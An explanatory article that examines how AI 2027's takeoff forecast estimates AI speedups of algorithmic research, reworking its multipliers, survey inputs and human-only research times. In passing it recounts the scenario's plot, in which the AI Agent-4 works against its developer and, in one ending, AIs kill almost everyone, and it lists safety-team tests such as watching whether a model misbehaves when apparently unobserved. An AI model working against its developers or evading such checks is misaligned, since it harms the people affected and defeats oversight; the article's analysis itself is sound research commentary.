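# How much AI speeds up capabilities research and alignment research in AI 2027's takeoff model

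## What is AI 2027, and what does its takeoff forecast claim?

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, published on 3 April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. The story follows a company whose AI systems take over AI research. Within about a year, these systems go from outdoing the best human programmers to outdoing the best humans at every cognitive task. The group published several forecasts alongside the story to explain its numbers. One of them, the takeoff forecast, estimates how much AI speeds up capabilities research (research that makes AI systems able to do more). It gives no estimate for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on checking that they do), although the story's ending depends on both kinds of research.

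The scenario has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was reckless, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, described how the five divided the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland focused on the timelines and takeoff forecasts towards the end of the project, Thomas Larsen worked on all parts of the story, Romeo Dean wrote the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

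In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invent a leading American AI company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm. They place its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's successive models are named Agent-0 to Agent-5. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, depending on how OpenBrain responds to signs that Agent-4 is working against it. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and switches to a design that humans can monitor, and humans stay in control.

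The timeline in AI 2027 is faster than its authors' central estimates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion (the period when AIs improve AI research, producing better AIs that improve it further) moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

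### Two forecasts with one meeting point

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will develop a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this happens in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story, and estimates how long it then takes to reach superintelligence.

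In principle, someone can reject the assumed arrival date of the superhuman coder and still accept the takeoff numbers. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, an Alignment Forum post on the timelines forecast, gives three overall forecasts for the superhuman coder, centred on 2030, 2028 and 2033, all later than the date the takeoff forecast takes as given. But Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a later superhuman coder would also mean a slower takeoff, since difficulty reaching that milestone is evidence that the next ones will be hard to reach too. The takeoff dates below are therefore conditional on the superhuman coder arriving early.

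Neither forecast reflects what the AI Futures Project now believes. In December 2025 the group replaced both with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did.

### What the progress multiplier measures

AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to increases in computing power, or compute, and the other half to algorithmic progress. Using more compute to train or run a model makes the AI more capable but also more expensive. Algorithmic progress means better methods for turning a given amount of compute into capability. It includes new paradigms, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models.

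The takeoff forecast covers progress in algorithms and data but leaves out growth in compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reason is that researchers can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train the next AI, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. If AI is going to speed up AI research within months, it therefore has to do so mainly through software.

AI 2027 uses the AI R&D progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. The multiplier compares two versions of the leading AI project, neither of which can add much compute. The first uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research, while the second can't use AIs newer than 2024. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second project needs to make the progress the first makes in one week.

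The comparison needs some further rules, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call inelegant. The unaided project may still study AIs as experimental subjects and use them in what they call a static role, such as generating training data. It may not use them to write experiment code or choose experiments. It has the human staff that OpenBrain would have had if hiring had followed past trends, regardless of how OpenBrain's actual staff has changed. Without that rule, a company's multiplier would jump if it dismissed researchers it no longer needed, even though its AI had not changed.

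Two features of the definition are easy to miss, and both make the headline numbers less dramatic than they look.

- The multiplier applies to algorithmic progress only. When the story has a 4x multiplier, Kokotajlo and colleagues translate it into roughly a doubling of overall progress, and they translate 10x into about 5x. The arithmetic is a simple average: half of progress at ten times the normal rate and half at the normal rate comes to 5.5.
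- The multiplier is a relative speed. Suppose that ordinary human research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) every year. With a 100x multiplier the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs run into the same limits after about 18 to 37 days.

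The multiplier accounts for everything that slows research down in practice, such as waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that codes 30 times as fast as a person gets a multiplier far below 30.

The progress multiplier does not measure alignment research. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team does this research by, among other things, giving separate copies of a model the same problem and looking for contradictions, building deliberately misaligned models to test remedies on, tracing small parts of a model's internal workings, and staging situations in which a model could misbehave apparently unobserved. A discovery that made a model reliably honest but no more capable would not change the multiplier as defined above. A multiplier of 25 therefore can't be used to tell whether alignment research is going 25 times as fast, twice as fast or no faster.

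### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. They attach numbers to the milestones' short descriptions ("superhuman", "vastly better"), which would otherwise be too loose to forecast.

- Superhuman coder (SC): with 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would on average do the coding tasks of AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's top coder. Coding here includes implementing experiments. It does not include thinking of them or deciding which matter most.
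- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): the same two factors of 30, but now for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): the same speed and numbers again, with a further jump in skill. The gap between the SAR and the SIAR is twice the gap between an automated version of the company's median researcher and the SAR.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI that beats the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice the margin by which that professional beats the median one. The comparison is with a whole field here, not with the staff of one company.

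The gap is a ratio, so "twice the gap" means applying that ratio twice. If the best researcher's labour is worth three times the median researcher's, then a SIAR's is worth nine times the best researcher's.

The factor of 30 for speed also needs care. It means that a task takes one thirtieth of the time, however fast the AI "thinks", and it leaves out time spent waiting for experiments. An agent may consist of several copies of a model working together. In the story OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the authors count as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is about 30 times the research staff they project for OpenBrain in 2027. (The definition in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* multiplies the number of human research engineers instead of researchers, so the two forecasts do not meet at quite the same point.)

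A superhuman coder may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Human scientists would still decide what to investigate, each directing large teams of AI agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the first superhuman coder might also be a superhuman researcher, if coding is the last of the necessary skills that AI develops.

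### The numbers in the story and in the forecast

In the story, the multiplier rises with each new model:

| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | State of OpenBrain's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5x | Agent-1 helps researchers with coding |
| January 2027 | 3x | Agent-2 is almost as good as top human experts at research engineering |
| March 2027 | 4x | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder |
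| June 2027 | 10x | Agent-3 copies do most of the research, with human feedback |
| August 2027 | 25x | AIs dominate AI research |
| September 2027 | about 50x | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

Most of the rise comes in the six months after March 2027. At 50x, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

The forecast divides takeoff into gaps between milestones. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans would need to cross it without AI help. They then simulate the crossing with a multiplier that rises from one milestone's value to the next. They base the multipliers on small surveys of researchers and on their own judgement.

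| Milestone | Forecast date: median (80% interval) | Date in the story | Multiplier in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (taken as given) | March 2027 | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000x |

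The claim of a takeoff in "about a year" comes from the thirteen months between March 2027 and the median date for superintelligence. The interval around that median is very wide, ranging from superintelligence within three months of the superhuman coder to no superintelligence by the end of the century. A takeoff lasting decades would be much slower than the median forecast but still within the interval.

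The true uncertainty is probably wider than the table suggests, because the simulation treats each multiplier as a known number. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model this uncertainty, or growth in compute for training and experiments, which would tend to make the takeoff faster. They also say that the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's. They asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates too. The forecasters' combined estimate for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher was October 2027, somewhat later in the year than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, with an interval from March 2027 to April 2029.

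The superhuman coder gives a 4x speedup in AI 2027's story and a 5x speedup in its takeoff forecast, even though the story's note on the 4x figure refers readers to the forecast for the reasoning. The difference is small, and the authors call both numbers guesses.

The gap looks larger for the superhuman researcher. The multiplier is about 50x in the story's September chapter, where the title describes Agent-4 as one, compared with 25x in the forecast. Labelling may explain some of this. An appendix to the story dates the superhuman researcher to August 2027, when the story's multiplier is 25x, the same as in the forecast. On that dating, Agent-4 has already passed the milestone by September and is moving toward the next one, for which the forecast has 250x. Superintelligence arrives four months earlier in the story than the forecast's median date.

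Much of the mismatch comes from the order in which the team worked. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came relatively late, and that making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped the team decide how far apart to place the milestones, but otherwise it mainly set out their reasoning, and they never transferred its output exactly into the plot. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they kept adjusting the forecasts after fixing the story's sequence of events, and that with so much uncertainty they find the story's dates nearly as plausible as their own medians. The forecast's 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x are the better figures for judging whether the speedups are reasonable, because those are the ones with written arguments behind them.

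## How were the research speedups of 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x estimated?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's 5x by listing the ways faster coding could help research and guessing the size of each. They based the superhuman researcher's 25x mostly on small surveys of AI researchers. They reached 250x and 2,000x by assuming that a pattern among human researchers continues above the human range. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast is very sensitive to these inputs. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

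### Why coding 100 times as fast gives only 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the superhuman coder speeds up coding by about 100x in total, accounting for both the number of AI coders and their 30x speed. Research as a whole speeds up far less because researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean, and the superhuman coder helps much less with these tasks. Similarly, the AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

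Suppose a project needs one week of coding and one week of running experiments. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes just over one week instead of two, so it goes slightly less than twice as fast. The whole company could gain even less. While one team writes code, the company's chips are running another team's experiments, so finishing the code early may only lengthen the queue for chips.

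Most of the gain therefore has to come from using the chips better. The authors guessed a range for each way this could happen and for a possible drawback.

| Factor | What would change | Guessed range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | The company can give most of its chips to one urgent project | 1.5x to 3x | 2.12x |
| Smaller experiments | Teams put more effort into research that needs less compute | 1.2x to 2x | 1.55x |
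| Less waste | AIs catch bugs before a run and stop failing runs early | 1.2x to 2x | 1.55x |
| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1x to 1.5x | 1.28x |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8x to 1x | 0.89x |

Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high figures (the square root of their product), which suits numbers that will be multiplied. Multiplying the midpoints gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or about 5.8x.

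Flexible prioritisation is the largest factor. If a company's most valuable project has 20% of its chips, the authors guess that giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would do little of value while the team wrote its next experiment. With near-instant coding, the next experiment could start almost as soon as the last one ended, and the project could go about five times as fast. The other projects would have to wait, and the authors estimate the whole company's gain at 1.5x to 3x.

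The 5.8x estimate has a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. The ranges for the five factors produce that interval if their errors are independent, which they may not be. For example, if companies already use their chips nearly as well as they can, then better prioritisation, smaller experiments and less waste would all help less than estimated. The total is 1.9x with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18x with every factor at the top.

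Kokotajlo and Lifland then settle on 5x. They think the number could be higher because the superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments for the next model. But they may also have missed some bottlenecks, and an extended version of the same calculation gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman researcher. They call 5x "just a guess" and don't base it on any survey answers.

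### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

For the superhuman researcher, which also chooses and interprets experiments, the authors estimated the multiplier in three ways.

| Method | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying separate factors, as for the coder | 417x | 130x to 1,900x |
| Building up a hypothetical company step by step | 26x | 8x to 139x |
| Adjusting researchers' direct estimates | 24x | 5x to 112x |

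AI 2027 gets the 417x estimate by starting from the superhuman coder's 5x and applying seven more factors. Four extend the coder's gains in prioritisation, debugging, smaller experiments and fancier experiments. Two cover better research taste, with 2x to 8x from the quantity of AI thinking and 1.5x to 5x from its quality. The seventh is a larger penalty for lack of diversity, 0.3x to 1x. The midpoints multiply to about 370x, a little below the published figure. AI 2027 sets the 417x estimate aside because it "feels too high", and considers the other two estimates more reliable.

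Interviews with AI researchers give some reason to distrust this kind of multiplication. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated the effects of fully automating their company's research. They estimated the speedup from separate factors, such as experiments without bugs, and the speedup to AI progress overall. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that multiplying the separate factors gives a geometric mean of 14x, while the estimates of the overall speedup average about 5x.

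But much of that excess comes from one researcher, whose four factors multiply to about 2,800x (taking the midpoint of each range), compared with a direct answer of 20x. The two researchers with the smallest factors show no clear excess. One's factors multiply to about 1.9x, compared with a direct answer of 1.5x to 3x, and the other's multiply to about 1.5x, compared with a direct answer of 3x to 10x. Multiplying guesses can produce a very wrong number, but these interviews don't show that the number is always too high.

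The 5x estimate for the superhuman coder comes from the same method that AI 2027 rejected for the next milestone, and there is no survey-based estimate to check it against.

### Reworking the 26x estimate

The calculation starts with a simplified company that replaces each researcher and engineer with a digital copy working 30 times as fast. If nothing else limited progress, research would go 30 times as fast. But the chips are no faster, so the copies have one thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. The result therefore depends on an estimate of how much this would slow them down.

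The authors had two informal polls to draw on:

- On Twitter, 185 people answered how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 20% faster and 37% said more than twice as fast. The rest chose an option in between, which puts the median between 1.2x and 2x.
- On Slack, a handful of AI safety researchers answered the same question, with a median of 1.18x. They also estimated how fast they would go with only a tenth of their compute. The median was 0.6 of their current speed, with answers from 0.2 to 1.

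Only the question about losing compute bears directly on the calculation. Its six data points come from five answers, because one respondent gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work and both were counted.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought research at the leading companies depends more on compute than the work of the people they polled does. In their summary table they describe the 40% as a survey result, but it is their own adjustment, and it makes their multiplier lower than the poll alone would.

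The next step is to get from ten times less compute to thirty times less. The authors assume that every tenfold cut multiplies research speed by 0.4. Thirty is ten to the power of about 1.48, so the remaining speed is:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

The footnote in AI 2027's takeoff model has the same formula but mistakenly gives the answer as 0.22. With 0.22, the fast copies make progress at 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times the normal rate, which AI 2027 rounds to 7x. With the correct value, the rate is about 7.75x. The table shows the remaining steps for both versions.

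| Change to the hypothetical company | Factor | Published total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | 7x (corrected: 7.75x) | 7x | 7.75x |
| There are also 30 times as many of them | 3x | 21x | 23x |
| All are as good as the best researcher | 2.5x | 52x | 58x |
| They are less diverse than human staff | 0.25x to 0.95x | 26x | 28x |

The slip lowers the final estimate by about two, which is small compared with the interval of 8x to 139x. The choice of 0.4 affects the estimate much more. With the Slack median of 0.6, the first step gives about 14x and the final estimate is about 52x. With the lowest Slack answer, 0.2, the final estimate is about 10x.

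The authors also realised afterwards that AIs need no sleep, so copies that think 30 times as fast as a person might do 60 or 100 times as much work. Lifland would therefore raise the first step to about 10x, which would bring the total to about 37x. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7x, partly because the polls asked about a tenfold change in compute and he does not want to extrapolate much beyond that.

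Even thirtyfold may be too high. If the 0.4 rule worked in both directions, ten times more compute would make research 2.5 times as fast, but the Slack respondents' median was only 1.18x and the Twitter median was below 2x. Losing compute therefore seems to slow research more than gaining it speeds research up. If the slowdown keeps getting steeper as compute shrinks, the fast copies would lose more speed than the formula predicts.

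The factor of 3 for having 30 times as many workers comes from brainstorming what the extra workers could do when there are too few chips to give each of them experiments. They could watch experiments as they run and stop them early, think harder about the design of each one, or move to work that needs little compute for experiments, such as machine learning theory, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). AI 2027 gives a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6x for this factor.

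The 2.5x for quality draws on a survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x. The authors had guessed 4x before seeing them.

A real company already has some excellent researchers, so raising everyone to the top level would gain less than 6.25x. AI 2027 assumes the gain would be half as large on a logarithmic scale, which makes it the square root of 6.25, or 2.5x. The survey supports the 6.25x figure, but the choice of half is a judgement.

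The authors say they "wildly guess" the adjustment for lack of diversity. The middle of their range is about 0.49x, which roughly halves the final estimate. They have no data to support this guess, and it changes the estimate far more than the arithmetic slip does.

### Where the 24x comes from

The remaining estimate starts from the five interviews, held in March 2024. The interviewees imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, equally skilled but working 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. They estimated how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of AI progress at the normal pace, though some chose other periods. Forethought published each person's answers.

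| Researcher | Normal time, and time with automation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2x to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10x; 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x; 5x to 10x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise these answers as roughly 5x, their geometric mean. Without Researcher 3's answer, the mean falls to about 3.5x. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected most of it to come early, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods.

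AI 2027 then doubles the 5x, because the interviewees estimated overall AI progress while the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. If half of overall progress continues at its normal rate, the algorithmic half must go 9 times as fast to produce a 5x overall speedup, so doubling it to 10x is slightly generous. Finally, AI 2027 multiplies by 2.5, because the interviewees imagined copies of ordinary employees while the superhuman researcher matches the best one. This gives 5 × 2 × 2.5 = 25x, or 24x before rounding.

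The authors were surprised that the 24x came out so close to the 26x, and they chose 25x as their forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, both estimates use the same 2.5x from the same eight friends, so if that number is wrong, both estimates are wrong. Second, only the 26x includes a penalty for lack of diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who would differ from one another as much as the employees do. Superhuman researchers would mostly be copies of each other, so the penalty should apply to the 24x too. Including it would cut the 24x to about 12x.

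Before the adjustments for quality and diversity, both methods estimate the speedup for a company with 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast. The step-by-step calculation gives 21x, while the interviews give about 10x after the doubling. The final numbers match despite this twofold gap because the diversity penalty lowers only the higher estimate.

### What such small samples can show

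Even if the five interviewees had been a random sample of researchers at leading companies, the median researcher's answer would still be very uncertain. There would be about a 94% chance that it lies between the lowest and highest of the five answers, which were 1.5x and 20x. After AI 2027's adjustments, that range becomes roughly 7x to 100x.

The samples were not random either. Forethought's interviewers found their five interviewees through professional contacts and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The eight people behind the 2.5x estimate were friends of the authors. The Twitter poll was much larger, but anyone who saw it could answer, and its question about gaining compute has little effect on the final number.

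A larger survey could fix the sampling problem, but it would still measure only what researchers expect in a situation that none of them has experienced. Some of the questions are closer to their experience than others. A researcher who has had to wait for chips has some basis for guessing what a tenfold cut in chips would do, whereas nobody has worked at a company with 30 fast copies of every employee. The surveys are reasonable evidence that informed people find a large speedup plausible and disagree about its size by a factor of ten or more, but they can't show whether it would be 12x, 25x or 50x.

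### Extending the pattern to 250x and 2,000x

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked the eight friends they surveyed about research taste separately from engineering. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. They use this smaller number for AIs more capable than the superhuman researcher, because by then engineering is so abundant that more skill at it might add little.

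The superintelligent researcher is, by definition, two such steps above the superhuman one. Each step multiplies the speed of research by 3.25, so the increase is:

3.25 × 3.25 = 10.6, or about 10x

Multiplying the 25x by 10 gives 250x. Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the survey answer. If the true gap in taste between the median and best researchers were 2x, the multiplier would be 100x, and if it were 5x, the multiplier would be 625x. The calculation also assumes that improvements in taste are worth as much above the human range as within it. The survey doesn't provide evidence for this because it covered only human researchers.

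To reach 2,000x, AI 2027 estimates how many more jumps of this size separate the superintelligent researcher from superintelligence. It counts a bit less than one jump for outdoing the best people in a whole field instead of one company, and about half a jump for extending the AI's abilities from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. The total is 1.25 jumps. At 10x per jump, research would speed up by another 10^1.25, or about 18x, for an overall multiplier of about 4,400x. AI 2027 then lowers the 18x to 8x, and 250 × 8 gives 2,000x.

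Neither the 1.25 jumps nor the 8x comes from a survey. AI 2027 applies the shading because it expects returns to research effort to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Falling returns would clearly make superintelligence take longer to build. It is less clear why they would make a superintelligence slower at research once it exists, unless better taste also becomes less useful near those limits. The half jump for other fields is questionable too, since an AI could become much better at law or medicine without getting any faster at AI research.

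### How much better than humans could AI choose experiments?

The two largest multipliers depend on Kokotajlo and Lifland's claims that human researchers already differ a great deal in research taste, even within one leading company, and that AI could eventually go far beyond the best of them. They estimate the possible gain from choosing experiments better at 1,000x or more, not counting any gain from carrying them out better.

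Their evidence for variation among humans is the survey, their conversations with researchers at AI companies, and the very high pay that these companies offer their best people. High pay is consistent with large differences in value between researchers, but it does not show how much of that difference comes from taste rather than engineering skill, leadership or knowledge of a competitor's methods. There is little direct measurement of this. *TastyBench* tries to test whether language models can predict which research approaches will pay off before anyone tries them, using how quickly papers gather citations as a stand-in for taste. It notes that there is little previous work on how much AI research would speed up with better taste.

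The argument that research taste can go well beyond the best human's is more speculative. AI 2027 finds no sign that differences in taste shrink near the top of the human range, so it argues that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit. It suggests that among a thousand or a million Earths' worth of people, someone would have perhaps ten times better taste than anyone alive today, meaning that they would need a tenth of the resources to make the same algorithmic progress. That person would loosely match the superintelligent researcher. AI could then go further, because its designers can vary things that human biology holds fixed, such as brain size and the way the brain learns.

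The argument makes it plausible that the best humans are below the limit, but gives little indication of how far below it they are. AI 2027 acknowledges that this is hard to reason about, and compares the problem to that of a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, then wonders how deep the water is miles from shore.

Some of the interviewees behind the 24x figure disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people are already excellent at it and that noise in the results limits further improvement. In another comment, an interviewee's first reaction was that near-optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". A researcher with the opposite view suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that could pick them out in advance would gain a lot.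 Forethought's interviews can't resolve this disagreement, but they show that not everyone with direct experience of the work shares the assumption behind the two largest numbers.

In the AI 2027 story, the multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence and reaches 1,000,000x by 2035. The authors put little effort into estimating where it would level off, and they think the story would go basically the same way if it stopped at 1,000x. They also doubt that a number this large has a clear meaning, since the multiplier would be infinite for any discovery that humans could never have made without AI.

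## How does the model get from superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take without AI help, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up research. Their central estimates without AI help are 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, 19 more years to the superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 years to superintelligence, for a total of 118 years. With a speedup that rises from 5x to 2,000x, those 118 years of research take about ten months.

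Human-only time is how long the staff of a company that has just built a superhuman coder would need to reach the next milestone if they couldn't use it for research. The estimates assume that the staff stays the same size, that the company gets no new chips, and that it can't use more compute to train a model than it used to train the superhuman coder. They also include any slowdown as the easier discoveries run out.

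Dividing human-only time by the multiplier works because the multiplier compares AI-assisted and unaided research on the same problems. Lifland explained to AXRP why the comparison has to be at the same stage of research. An AI that could make today's research a million times as fast might still make little progress if algorithms were close to their limits. Its multiplier would be enormous, but humans alone would also need an enormous amount of time to find the next improvement.

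Lifland considers the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Small surveys helped with the multipliers, but there were none for these times. Kokotajlo had some ideas about how long the steps would take, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from them to further milestones.

### Four years from coder to researcher

The estimate for the first step depends on why a superhuman coder might not already be a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possible reasons.

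| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Human-only time: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

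The 15% chance of no gap reflects how bad people are at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. An AI that learns to code at a superhuman level may pick up the skills needed for research along the way. Or great scientists and great engineers may differ mainly in knowledge rather than in general skills such as planning and noticing when they are stuck.

If the superhuman coder does lack some research skills, it may be because it hasn't practised them. It could practise in training environments, which are sets of tasks with some way of scoring an AI's attempts. The authors suggest tasks such as managing a team of AI coders to replicate a paper, or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. Scoring is the main difficulty, because nobody knows the right answer to many research questions. Some coding tasks are also hard to score. For example, no simple test shows whether a program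 does what a scientist wanted. The authors think that whatever method solved this for coding might also work for research with some adjustment.

The AI could also need much more compute to practise research than to practise coding, because the research projects might last years instead of months. The company in the thought experiment can't buy more compute, so its researchers would first need to make training more efficient.

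The last possibility is that better practice isn't enough, because research requires an AI to learn from far fewer examples than current methods allow, or without a reliable score. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a problem to take years but not decades to solve, because AI researchers have overcome several similar barriers in the past decade.

The early date assumed for the superhuman coder also makes a long gap between it and superintelligence less likely, but we can't infer from that date whether the gap is two years or ten.

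AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years for the remaining 85% of cases. Elsewhere, it puts the upper end at 20 years. Combining the cases directly gives an upper end of about 12 years, which is closer to 10 than to 20.

### Deriving the 19 years

The estimate for the second step comes from a simple model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies AI's research ability by the same amount. Each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. If a field has had 10 years of research, its next doubling takes 10 more years, and the one after that takes 20.

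AI 2027 then compares the second step, from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, with an earlier step, from an AI as good as the company's median researcher to the superhuman researcher. The second step is twice as large by definition, so it should take twice as many doublings of effort.

The calculation needs two estimates:

- By the time AI matches the median researcher, the research behind it amounts to about 10 years' work at the 2025 rate. The authors call this a quick estimate.
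- Humans would need about 5 more years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. This is the 4 years from the superhuman coder plus a little extra, because AI would probably match the median researcher slightly before it became a superhuman coder.

Total effort rises from 10 to 15 years over this earlier stretch, which is a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. Twice as many doublings means multiplying by 1.5 twice, or by 2.25. Total effort must then rise from 15 years to 33.75, and the difference is the human-only time:

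15 × 2^(2 × log2(15/10)) − 15 = 15 × 2.25 − 15 = 18.75 ≈ 19 years

The answer depends heavily on the 5-year estimate. If humans needed 10 years for the earlier stretch, total effort would double from 10 to 20 years, then have to quadruple to 80, so the second step would take 60 years instead of 19. The estimate's 80% interval runs from 1 year, which gives 2.3 years for the second step, to 25 years, which gives 394. The published interval for the second step is 2.3 to 380 years, so nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty about this estimate.

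The 10-year estimate matters less. Doubling it to 20 years while keeping the 5 would shorten the second step from 19 years to about 14.

### Deriving the 95 years

The last step uses the same model. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the same 1.25 jumps that they used for the 2,000x multiplier, and raise the number to 1.5 to allow for worsening returns to research. With their central values, total effort has to grow from 33.75 years by a factor of 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4:

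33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75 ≈ 80 years

The published median of 95 years comes from drawing many combinations of inputs from their ranges, so it needn't equal the result for the median inputs. The model's range for the distance is 0.3 to 7.5 times the previous gap. Because the distance is an exponent in the formula, the 80% interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. They also say progress could conceivably slow dramatically before superintelligence if it had to come from software alone. The million years is best read as a chance that software research gets stuck, not as a literal estimate of how long humans would take.

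### Converting human years into calendar time

The authors assume that the multiplier rises exponentially during each step, and they calculate the calendar time by simulation. A formula gives almost the same central results. It is a reconstruction from their description, not a formula they published. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from a to b, then:

calendar time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

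H/a is how long the step would take if the multiplier stayed at its starting value, and the other factor accounts for the multiplier's rise. The first step's 4 years would take 0.8 years at a constant 5x. Because the multiplier rises to 25x, the other factor is (1 − 5/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.8/1.61, or about 0.5, so the step takes about 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time from the formula | Published median |
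|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Most of the difference in the first row arises because the formula leaves out the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including it lowers the median to about 0.34 years and gives a 90th percentile of about 0.96 years, close to the published 0.95.

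The formula assumes that the multiplier rises with the share of the work completed, as it does in the code for the group's timelines forecast. If the multiplier rose with calendar time instead, the second and third steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years. The published medians fit the formula's assumption much better.

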